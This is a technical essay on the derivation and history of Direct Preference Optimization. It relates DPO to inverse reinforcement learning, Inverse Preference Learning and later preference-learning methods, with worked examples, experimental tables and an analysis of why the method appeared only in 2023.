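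r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ V(s′) ].

They call the right side the inverse soft Bellman operator and prove that, for a fixed policy, every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward.

A policy alone determines the reward less precisely than Q does, because it contains less information. At the start of the example, Q is 1.039 for "The" and 1 for "A". Adding 5 to both would leave the policy unchanged but would imply that each first word earned 5 more points. Q therefore contains the level of the soft value, but normalizing the policy's probabilities removes it.

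Garg and colleagues rewrote the inverse reinforcement learning objective in terms of Q, so their method trains Q directly on demonstrations. The learned Q then determines both the policy and the reward. The normalizing term remains, but with a small set of actions it can be computed directly as the log-sum-exp of the Q-values in each state.

The method learned from demonstrations, which show good behavior but not how much better it is than a particular alternative. Stefano Ermon co-developed the method and later co-wrote the DPO paper.

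### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, applied the same inversion to human comparisons. They wanted to simplify preference-based control, which can require up to four networks: a reward model, one or two Q-functions and a policy. Errors in the reward model affect the Q-function and, through it, the policy.

In Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), a person watches two short clips of behavior and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this choice from the total reward of each clip. IPL replaces each reward in that total with r_Q(s,a), the reward that the inverse soft Bellman operator computes from the Q-function.

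For a preferred clip w and a rejected clip l, the loss is

−log σ( Σ_t r_Q(s_t^w, a_t^w) − Σ_t r_Q(s_t^l, a_t^l) ) + λ × average of r_Q².

(The paper leaves out the minus sign.) DPO's loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

DPO and IPL both replace the reward model in the Bradley–Terry formula with a quantity computed from the trained network. DPO's loss trains the final policy, whereas IPL alternates between two updates and then extracts a policy.

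1. **Fit the comparisons.** Update Q with the loss above, holding V fixed.
2. **Fit the soft value.** Update V to minimize the average of e^z − z − 1 over recorded actions, where z = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β.
3. **Extract the policy.** Train the policy to imitate recorded actions, each weighted by exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

The policy is extracted by weighted regression, as in AWR. The loss for V comes from an earlier method, Extreme Q-learning. It is lowest when e^z averages one, so that V(s) = β log E[exp(Q(s,a)/β)], with the average taken over actions from π_ref. A network therefore learns β times the logarithm of the normalizing constant from recorded actions. In the three-response example, with the rewards as Q-values and β = 1, the loss is lowest at V = 1.027.

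The squared term penalizes large implied rewards, which fixes their overall level and discourages erratic rewards that fit the comparisons equally well. Hejna and Sadigh found that training on comparisons alone gave poor results.

#### How closely it matches DPO

In an appendix to the revised paper, Hejna and Sadigh derive DPO from IPL and conclude that it is a special case. With a single choice there is no next state, so the implied reward is Q. The single-choice identity then makes Q the log-ratio reward plus V(x), and V(x) cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. They print Z where they need log Z, and they leave out the temperature.

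That is right about the main idea but overstated as a description of the two algorithms. The derivation uses only the comparison term. If it included the squared penalty, V(x) would remain in the loss. The derivation must also write Q in terms of the policy, a substitution IPL never makes in training. This substitution lets DPO do without the Q and value networks as well as the reward model.

The substitution would have helped less with clips of robot behavior, because a network would still have to estimate the soft values at the start and end of each clip.

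#### What the experiments found

The main experiments used eight sets of recorded behavior from simulated walking robots and robot arms, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. The scores below are averages over five runs. "Reward network" is Hejna and Sadigh's own two-stage version, which trains a reward model and then applies the same reinforcement learning method, implicit Q-learning. Preference Transformer is a larger reward model that uses past behavior, and its scores come from its original paper.

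| Data | True reward | Preference Transformer | Reward network | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay data | 83.1 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 73.6 | 69.0 | 103.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, replay data | 73.1 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 59.9 |
| Walker, with expert data | 107.8 | 110.1 | 109.1 | 108.5 |
| Lifting a cube, skilled operators | 96.8 | 91.8 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Lifting a cube, mixed operators | 86.8 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
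| Moving a can, skilled operators | 74.5 | 69.7 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| Moving a can, mixed operators | 56.3 | 50.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Average standard deviation | 11.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 4.8 |

Hejna and Sadigh count IPL as equal to or better than the reward network on six of the eight datasets, but that count includes close results, and IPL's average was higher on only two. Across all eight, IPL and Preference Transformer both averaged 79.2, while the reward network averaged 83.7. Most of the gap between IPL and the reward network comes from Hopper with expert data, where results varied so much that even the true reward gave a standard deviation of 41. The results support the claim that competitive scores don't require a separate reward model, but not the claim that removing it raises scores.

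IPL's results were more consistent from run to run. Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to the absence of reward-model errors. But they also note that the implied reward keeps changing along with the policy, which sometimes makes training unstable. On several datasets, IPL did better partway through training than at the end.

In a second set of tests, a program with access to the true reward made 500 to 4,000 comparisons for each of five robot-arm tasks. IPL had the higher average in 11 of the 20 combinations of task and dataset size. With 4,000 comparisons, IPL succeeded at pressing a button 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the reward network. However, it succeeded at sweeping an object into a hole 66% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward network. Both methods almost always failed at an assembly task.

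Removing the reward network reduced the parameter count by only 20%, from about 348,000 to 279,000. Preference Transformer had 2.9 million. Removing the network mattered more when the team limited both methods to about 14,000 parameters. On a drawer-opening task, the reward network was then too small to fit the data, and IPL did better.

These tests provide less evidence about the KL formula than about replacing the reward with Q. To match earlier work, the team estimated V in the main experiments with implicit Q-learning's asymmetric squared error instead of the exponential loss. At their setting, the squared error would give a value of 0.98 in the three-response example at any temperature, whereas the soft value is 1.03 at β = 1 and 1.31 at β = 0.5.

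#### Five days apart

Hejna and Sadigh posted their paper on May 24, 2023, and Rafailov and colleagues posted theirs on May 29. Hejna and Sadigh's version for a machine-learning workshop that summer doesn't cite DPO, but their November revision calls it concurrent work. Neither paper could have drawn on the other's publication, but both groups were at Stanford, so the dates don't rule out earlier conversations. By October, Hejna, Sadigh and Rafailov had co-written *Contrastive Preference Learning*.

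Hejna and Sadigh also noted that an implicit reward would be especially useful for language models, because reward models there are so large, and they listed RLHF for language as future work. Rafailov and colleagues don't discuss inverse reinforcement learning in their survey of related work.

### Which work had which ingredients

The papers use different symbols for the quantities in the inversion.

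| Source | Reward r | Reference π_ref | Temperature β | Normalizing constant Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz and Miller | u* | uniform | 1 | left implicit |
| Ziebart and colleagues | θᵀf | uniform | 1 | Z(θ) |
| Nachum and colleagues | r | uniform | τ | exp(V/τ) |
| Hejna and Sadigh | r | μ | α, or 1/β | exp(V*/α) |

DPO combines comparisons, a language model as the reference, and a reward written in terms of the policy. Ziegler and colleagues had two of these in 2019, and their work is included below for comparison.

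| Work | Learns from | Form of the reward | Reference policy | Normalizing term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz and Miller (1993) | Survey data on choices | Formula with fitted parameters | Uniform | Cancels from the odds |
| Ziebart and colleagues (2008) | Demonstrated routes | Weighted road features | Uniform | Computed over a set of routes |
| Finn and colleagues (2016) | Demonstrations | Separate model | Uniform | Learned as one number |
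| Fu and colleagues (2017) | Demonstrations | Separate network | Uniform | Learned for each state |
| Nachum and colleagues (2017) | Observed rewards | Supplied by the task | Uniform | Learned for each state |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Comparisons of text | Separate network | Pretrained language model | Avoided by using PPO |
| *IQ-Learn* (2021) | Demonstrations | Q-function | Uniform | Computed from Q |
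| Hejna and Sadigh (May 2023) | Comparisons of robot behavior | Q-function | Policy that produced the data | Learned for each state |
| Rafailov and colleagues (May 2023) | Comparisons of text | Log-ratio of policies | Language model before preference training | Cancels between responses |

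## How comparing two responses removes the normalizing constant

For a complete response, the reward and the log-ratio reward differ by β log Z(x), an unknown that is the same for every response to a given prompt. A comparison between two responses to that prompt depends only on the difference in their rewards, so this term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues used this cancellation in DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without computing, learning or estimating Z.

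### The cancellation

Write the identity for each of the two responses and subtract one from the other:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π\*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π\*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ).

The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. They would not cancel if the responses answered different prompts, because each prompt has its own Z. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a human choice in terms of two policies:

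P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π\*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π\*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

To train a network π_θ, replace π\* with π_θ and make the observed choices as probable as possible. The DPO loss is

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

where the average runs over pairs in the dataset. This is the reward-model loss from RLHF with the log-ratio reward in place of a separate network. It needs only four numbers per pair, the log-probability of each response under each policy, and the model generates no text during training.

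In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratios reproduce the differences in reward.

| Response | Reward | Optimal ÷ reference probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.358 | −1.027 |
| B | 1 | 0.973 | −0.027 |
| C | 2 | 2.645 | 0.973 |

C's log-ratio is 1 higher than B's, so the model predicts that people prefer C to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, the same probability that the original rewards give. Before training, π_θ equals π_ref and every log-ratio is zero, so the model predicts even odds and the loss is 0.693. On comparisons of B and C, the optimal policy lowers the average loss to 0.582. No policy can achieve a lower average loss on these comparisons, because people choose B 27% of the time.

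The gradient for one pair is

−β σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ],

where r̂ is the log-ratio reward. A training step therefore makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, which weighted regression can't do directly. The factor in front is 0.5 at the start of training. It falls to 0.05 once the preferred response leads by 3, and rises to 0.95 if that response trails by 3. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising one probability and lowering the other without this factor. On summarization, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when". They blame the unlimited reward for making rejected text less likely.

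The cancellation also works when a person picks the best of several responses. Under the extended Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking a response is proportional to exp(r), and the identity gives

exp( r(x,y) ) = Z(x)^β ( π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )^β.

The factor Z(x)^β appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so

P(y_i is best) = ( π\*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) )^β / Σ_j ( π\*(y_j|x)/π_ref(y_j|x) )^β.

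The sum covers only the responses the person saw. In the example, the ratios 0.358, 0.973 and 2.645 give probabilities of 9% for A, 24.5% for B and 66.5% for C, the same as the rewards give. Rafailov and colleagues also derive the version for a full ranking, which is a series of such choices, first of the best response, then of the best of the rest, and so on. The loss that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 models a single choice among four responses.

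### Every reward has one log-ratio form

Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing the reward with a log-ratio does not restrict which comparisons or optimal policies can be represented, provided that π_ref gives every response some probability. They call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, since such rewards predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy. Under the same condition on π_ref, they show that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one log-ratio reward.

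To find it, take any reward r and subtract β log Z(x). By the identity, the remainder is the log-ratio reward of r's own optimal policy. To see that there is only one, suppose that two policies π and π′ have log-ratio rewards that differ by f(x). Then

π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp( f(x)/β ).

The probabilities on each side sum to one, so exp(f(x)/β) must equal 1 and f(x) must be zero.

Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and the rule that probabilities sum to one fixes that constant. Among the equivalent rewards, only the log-ratio form has Z(x) equal to 1. In the example at β = 0.5, the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.306, −0.306 and 0.694 in this form. Once training has fitted this reward, no reinforcement learning is needed, because the fitted network is already the optimal policy for it.

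The proof also assumes that Z(x) is finite, which excludes cases like the earlier example, where the reward is the number of tokens and β is low. Practical systems limit response length, which keeps Z(x) finite.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In a controlled test, a sentiment classifier replaced human raters. GPT-2 wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of movie reviews, and the classifier judged all six pairs for each opening. Because the classifier supplied the true reward, the team could plot that reward against KL divergence. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. In that case PPO was optimizing the right objective, so it must have stopped short of the optimum, as it had in the similar experiment by Ziegler and colleagues.

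For summarization, the team trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected for Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, with each method at its best sampling temperature. This temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens and is unrelated to β. At high temperatures, PPO got much worse, while DPO declined less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

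People who compared the two methods' Reddit summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The sample was 272, so the margin of error is about 6 points, and the raters agreed with each other on only 65% of these comparisons. When GPT-4 was asked only which summary was better, it chose DPO's 47% of the time. When it was also asked to consider concision, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. The team used the second prompt elsewhere because its results were closer to human judgments overall. Since GPT-4's choices changed with the prompt, the 54% result is only weak evidence that DPO was better, but reasonable evidence that it was about as good with much less computation.

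The third task was answering questions from users, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. DPO's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset and did about as well as the best of 128 samples chosen by a reward model. This test provides little evidence about PPO because the team tried only one PPO model, a public one, and couldn't get it to do better than the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model.

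### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Azar, Rowland and colleagues prove that the DPO and RLHF objectives have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences exactly. Their proof uses the true preference probabilities and allows the policy to take any form.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for finite data. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards, fitting the reward and then optimizing it leads to the same solutions as fitting the policy directly, however few comparisons there are. With a reference policy, the network must also be able to represent the best unrestricted solutions.

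Under these results, DPO and RLHF can still differ greatly in practice, partly because there may be many solutions. If the dataset for the three-response example compares only A and B, the DPO loss at β = 1 is lowest whenever B is 1.63 times as likely as A. Probabilities of 0.304, 0.496 and 0.200 for A, B and C meet this condition, and so do 0.038, 0.062 and 0.900. RLHF has the same set of solutions, one for each reward that C might have. But a reward model gives C a definite score, and the KL penalty, which RLHF measures on the policy's own samples, then determines how likely C should be. The DPO loss doesn't depend on how likely C is. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that methods like DPO need broader coverage than RLHF for this reason.

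A response that appears only rarely in the data can do more harm than one that never appears. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct problems with three choices in which the data cover the best choice well but include a single comparison with a bad one, which the bad choice wins by chance. For a dataset of any size, they find a case where this happens at least 9.8% of the time and lowers DPO's expected reward by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the value of β. In the reverse case, the model starts with the best policy available to it and gets worse because a good but rarely compared response loses one comparison by chance.

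The KL penalty also weakens when there are few comparisons per pair of responses. Azar and colleagues point out that if a response loses every comparison in the data, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives that response zero probability at any β. This can easily happen by chance. If people prefer C to B 73% of the time, three comparisons will all favor C 39% of the time. When each pair has only one comparison, as is common, every result is unanimous. RLHF has the same problem in theory, but engineers usually regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. Azar and colleagues instead propose IPO, a squared loss whose target is a log-ratio difference of 1/(2β) on each pair. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, which is large but finite.

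More data won't help if the network can't represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then fits the closest reward the policy can represent, where closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data. This can reverse preferences or lower the average reward, even with a reference that covers all responses equally.

In the three-response example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number, θ. It multiplies B's reference probability by e^θ and C's by e^(−θ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose also that 90% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% are between A and C, with unlimited data and β = 1. An unrestricted policy would recover the exact optimum from these comparisons.

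| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| One-number policy trained with DPO | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| One-number policy optimized for the true reward | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 1.13 |

B beats A in most of DPO's training comparisons, so DPO raises θ, which makes C less likely as a side effect. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would weight the three responses by how often the policy produces them, and would lower θ.

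RLHF is more vulnerable when the policy is flexible and the reward model isn't. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyzes both this case and the reverse, and notes that in practice engineers can often use a small reward model but not a small policy.

### What a separate reward model adds

Swamy and colleagues asked why RLHF usually beats DPO in later evaluations even though the two methods share an optimum. A reward model trained on the same preference data can't add information about human preferences, and neither can text that the policy generates.

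*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this on Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss throughout so that the algorithm couldn't be the cause of the difference. Ordinary DPO trained on the human comparisons. In "online" DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on those same human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The table, which uses results from a later version of the paper, gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones.

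| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO's advantage shows that a separate reward model can be worth keeping. It isn't evidence against the identity, because online DPO relies on the same cancellation.

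Swamy and colleagues tried to explain the gap by ruling out possible causes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so more data alone didn't explain the benefit. The gap also remained when all the training pairs came from a single model. However, a separate reward model predicted held-out human choices better than a policy's log-probabilities did, although both started from the same network and used the same data. Including the reference policy, as DPO does, made the policy's predictions even worse.

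Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a large one.

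The later version adds two tests in which writing should be no harder than judging. With summaries limited to two words, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary that the model wasn't given, online training left the score almost unchanged, at 0.352 against 0.354. Both results fit the explanation, but the overlap test is weaker evidence. A reward model without access to the human-written summary may be inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under any theory.

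### Scores instead of comparisons

Many tasks supply a score for each response, such as whether an answer to a mathematical problem is correct. Two scored responses are enough for the cancellation, with no need for the Bradley–Terry model. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, train the policy to minimize

( β [ log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − log( π_θ(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) ] − [ r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ] )².

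For C and B in the example, both brackets equal 1 at the optimum. In REBEL, the reference is the latest policy, so each round starts from the previous round's result. "REBEL: Reinforcement Learning via Regressing Relative Rewards" reports that the method matched or beat PPO and DPO on summarization with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

If every response has a score, a method can estimate Z(x) and train on one response at a time instead of comparing pairs. Path consistency learning did this in 2017 by training a network to predict the soft value. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a recent method, FlowRL, that trains a small network to predict Z(x).

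*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) changes the reward to make Z(x) easy to compute. It replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. If there are no ties, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z is always β(e^(1/β) − 1), or 1.718 at β = 1.

In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate Z from samples with a two-stage method, A\*-PO.

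1. **Estimate the soft value.** Draw N responses to each prompt from π_ref and compute V̂(x) = β log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β) ), which is β times the logarithm of the estimated Z(x).
2. **Fit the policy.** Draw one response per prompt from the current policy and minimize ( β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − ( r(x,y) − V̂(x) ) )².

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a single sample can't have an enormous reward. The estimate still fails on hard problems. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, eight samples will all be wrong 92% of the time, and V̂ will be zero. The method can skip such prompts.

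The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak memory | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 62.8% |
| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 74.6% |
| A\*-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 76.2% |

A\*-PO's time savings are much clearer than its accuracy gains. Its lead over PPO is nine problems out of 500, and with smaller models it scored slightly below the best alternative.

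These runs don't quite use the identity, because Brantley and colleagues set β to 0.5 when estimating the soft value and to 0.001 when fitting the policy. If two of the eight samples are correct, V̂ is 0.477, and the loss for a correct answer is zero only if that answer becomes e^523 times more likely than under the reference, which is impossible when the reference is already right a quarter of the time. With β so small, the log-ratio hardly affects the loss, and each update is close to an ordinary policy-gradient step with V̂ as the baseline. The experiment is therefore better evidence for computing a baseline in advance than for fitting the closed-form optimum.

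Training for the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and K2 replaces β log Z(x) with a cruder approximation, the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. This average is accurate when β is large but too low otherwise. In the three-response example at β = 1, it is 0.7, while β log Z(x) is 1.027.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that the exact solution of this loss maximizes the KL-regularized objective minus a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when any response becomes much more likely than before. The extra penalty makes updates smaller on problems that the model rarely solves. At β = 0.05, with rewards of 0 and 1, one exact KL-regularized update would raise the success rate on any problem of moderate difficulty to nearly 100%. With the average reward in place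 of β log Z(x), a success rate of 10% would rise to 90%, but a success rate of 1% would rise to only 38%.

The symbols in these papers translate as follows.

| Source | Reward r | Reference π_ref | Temperature β | Normalizing constant Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | r | π_ref | τ | left implicit |
| Gao and colleagues | r | π_t, the latest policy | 1/η | Z(x) |
| Brantley and colleagues | r | π_ref | β | exp(V\*/β) |
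| Xu and colleagues | r | π_t, the latest policy | τ | Z_t(x) |

Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the Kimi loss. It averaged 44.0% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 32.2% for GRPO and 44.0% for a more stable variant of GRPO. They also tried the theoretically correct loss on a 7-billion-parameter model, estimating Z(x) from 16 responses per prompt. Training was highly unstable and could collapse, even at a much higher temperature.

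## Why the step to DPO took so long

The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Date | Wait until May 2023 | What had become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | 2007 | 16 years | Training on actions weighted by exponentiated reward |
| Relative entropy policy search (REPS) | 2010 | 13 years | The optimum, also printed in logarithmic form |
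| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | 44 months | The optimum, a language model as reference and a loss for human choices |
| Korbak, Perez and Buckley | May 2022 | 12 months | The optimum as an explanation of fine-tuning |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 6 months | Mass demand for models trained this way |

Counting thirteen years from REPS to DPO overstates the delay. In 2010 there were no language models worth fine-tuning, and REPS dealt with sequences of actions, for which a comparison doesn't cancel all the unknown terms.

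The twelve months between the Bayesian paper and DPO understate the delay, because that paper reinterpreted the formula but added nothing that DPO needed. The 44 months after September 2019 are the hardest to explain, because by then a single paper contained everything DPO needed.

### Three equations in one paper

In their methods section, Ziegler and colleagues give the loss for training a reward model on a person's choice among four responses. With the sign arranged so that lower is better, it is

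−log( exp(r(x,y_b)) / Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)) ),

where y_b is the response the person picked. The next numbered equation is the penalized reward that PPO maximizes:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

The formula for the optimal policy comes a few pages later. At that optimum, R is the same for every response to a prompt, so r equals the log-ratio reward plus a constant. Substituting this into the loss cancels the constant and leaves DPO's loss for a choice among four responses. The team also rescaled the fitted reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but that would only have changed the appropriate β.

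They also had suitable data. For the two style tasks, they trained some models only on comparisons between the reference model's own outputs, and others on comparisons collected throughout training. People liked the two kinds of model about equally (50–50 on cheerful text and 48–52 on descriptive text). So they already had a fixed set of 5,000 comparisons that was good enough for PPO. Nobody knows whether a DPO-type loss would have worked on so few comparisons, but trying it would have required no new labels.

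Even their reward model was nearly a language model. They copied the pretrained network and replaced its output layer with one that produced a single number. DPO keeps the original output layer and computes the reward from the token probabilities.

However, the paper used the choice loss to learn a reward, and used the optimum only to check PPO when the reward was known. When PPO fell short of the optimum, more training was an obvious remedy and required no new method.

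### What the DPO authors remember

Latent Space's podcast episode *NeurIPS 2023 Recap* (2023), recorded at the conference where the DPO team presented its work, gives a first-hand account of the discovery. *neurips papers 2023.wav* (2024) is an automatic transcript. In the team's talk, Eric Mitchell describes PPO's many moving parts and says the team wanted to use the structure of the problem to simplify it.

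Archit Sharma explains at the poster that the team was looking at the equation for the optimum when Rafael Rafailov "did a bit of algebra", and they saw that they might be able to skip reinforcement learning. Sharma connects this to a general habit of checking whether a step can be removed when a method learns several things in sequence. Chelsea Finn, whose lab they worked in, urged them to hurry because "somebody might do it" first. They produced the paper in the three weeks before the conference deadline.

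In a note on contributions, Rafailov and colleagues add two starting points. Sharma had begun a discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO. Rafailov had proposed autoregressive reward models, which score a response token by token, as a language model generates it, and he then derived the DPO objective. The weighted-regression papers contain the formula for the optimum, and an interest in new kinds of reward model is a reason to solve that formula for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues don't say in the note that the two ideas were combined this way, but it is a plausible reading.

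These accounts explain how one group quickly found the step once it was looking for something like it. They don't explain why other people missed it, and the authors don't claim to know. Every explanation of the delay is therefore an inference from what people published.

### The normalizing constant as an obstacle

Perhaps researchers who had the formula saw its normalizing constant, Z, as an obstacle. Their work is consistent with this. Peng and colleagues dropped Z, Ziegler's team avoided it by using PPO, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues estimated it by sampling. Even Rafailov and colleagues present it as an obstacle before they cancel it.

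But Z is an obstacle only when deriving a policy from a reward. Going from a policy to a reward, it adds only one unknown constant per prompt, and people who worked with comparisons had known for decades that such constants have no effect on the comparisons. Rafailov's team calls this a well-known feature of ranking models and cites a statistics paper from 1975. Readers of the 2019 paper wouldn't have seen Z, because the paper used a proportionality sign instead.

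Few people tried the algebra, perhaps because the formula had a reputation for being intractable. But the algebra wasn't hard to finish.

### Reward first, policy second

In robot learning and control, the reward was usually given with the task, and researchers wanted to find the policy. Solving for the reward would only have recovered what they already knew. If this explanation is right, the inversion should first appear among people who observe behavior and want to infer preferences from it.

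Solving the formula for the reward was done first in economics and later in IQ-Learn and Inverse Preference Learning. Researchers who worked on the formula for language models, such as Korbak, Perez and Buckley, took the reward model as given.

This explanation fits RLHF poorly, because RLHF's users have to fit a reward rather than start with one, and they can choose its form. Ziegler's team did consider how to build the reward model, including which version of the language model to start from.

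The division of RLHF into steps may explain the delay. A team fits a reward model, freezes it, and passes it to PPO, which treats the reward as given, just as a robot learner would. The unknown is the reward in the first step and the policy in the second, so a researcher working on either step has no reason to write one unknown in terms of the other. DPO came from researchers who asked whether they could remove a step.

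This explanation fits the record from 2019 to 2022 better than the difficulty of computing Z does. It is hard to confirm, though, because it describes a habit of thought, and papers seldom mention questions that researchers didn't consider.

### Separate fields

Another possibility is that the ideas behind DPO were spread across researchers who didn't read each other's work. In that case, DPO should have come from a group that knew both robot learning and language models, and it did. Finn had led the 2016 work that put a policy's log-probability inside a classifier, Stefano Ermon had co-developed IQ-Learn, and Christopher Manning is a language researcher.

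Rafailov and colleagues cite the same mixture of work. For the optimal policy, they cite reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression from robot learning, and two language-model papers on distribution matching. They cite *Sequence Tutor* for the objective and Levine's tutorial for control as inference.

The 51 entries in the paper's current reference list don't include REPS, Todorov's and Kappen's control papers, or the Bayesian paper of May 2022. The team may have known of these works without citing them, but their absence suggests that the step didn't depend on any one of them. By 2023 the formula had reached language-model researchers by several routes.

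Separation between the fields can explain some of the wait between 2010 and 2019, although they had been in contact since at least 2017, when *Sequence Tutor* appeared. It cannot explain the 44 months from September 2019 to DPO, because one team had by then put the loss, the reference model and the optimum in one paper.

### The laboratories that had PPO

Large laboratories could afford PPO and knew how to run it, so they may have had little reason to look for a replacement. If so, the discovery was more likely to come from outside them, from people who found PPO a serious burden. DPO did come from a university, and Mitchell said PPO's complexity motivated the team.

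The laboratories also had reasons to keep a separate reward model. In the December 2023 Interconnects newsletter post *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, Nathan Lambert reports from conversations that the leading laboratories trained the reward model separately from the policy, and asks whether this separation is important for making RLHF stable at scale. A separate reward model can also score responses to new prompts without new human labels. In the DPO team's test on Reddit summaries, PPO trained on additional prompts in this way.

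Ziegler's team had its own evidence against relying on a fixed set of comparisons. In summarization, raters preferred the model that received fresh comparisons during training to the one that did not, 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. The team warned that some differences between its summarization runs could be noise, but a researcher who saw these results might still not have been excited by a method that trains only on old data.

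However, the same paper has a section on how hard the process was, which counts against the idea that laboratories were content. The system gathered labels, retrained the reward model and ran PPO all at once, so a bug in any part could break the whole run. The team proposed collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed between them. A DPO-type loss could have replaced both the reward model and PPO within each batch. But most of the complaints were about collecting labels live, and batches solved that problem without changing PPO.

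At least one large company was also looking for alternatives. On May 17, 2023, Google researchers posted SLiC-HF, which trains a language model directly on ranked responses without PPO. It doesn't use the closed-form optimum.

#### Could a laboratory have used it in secret?

A laboratory could have found the DPO loss earlier and not published it. The closest thing to evidence is a remark by Sharma in *neurips papers 2023.wav*. When asked whether John Schulman, PPO's lead author, then at OpenAI, had commented on DPO, Sharma replied that Schulman had tried it and said it works. Sharma added that OpenAI might be training its reward models on more than pairwise comparisons, which would make it less clear how to apply DPO.

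This is a second-hand report about the published method. If anything, it suggests that DPO was new to Schulman, because someone who already used the loss would have had less reason to test it. But Sharma also said that OpenAI hadn't told him what it was doing. Neither Sharma nor Lambert mentions any use before May 2023, but that is weak evidence about companies that kept such details private.

### Open models, data and demand

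Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. Most models that people called aligned had only been through supervised fine-tuning. If DPO had to wait for materials and for people who wanted to use them, several groups should have tried to replace PPO at about the same time.

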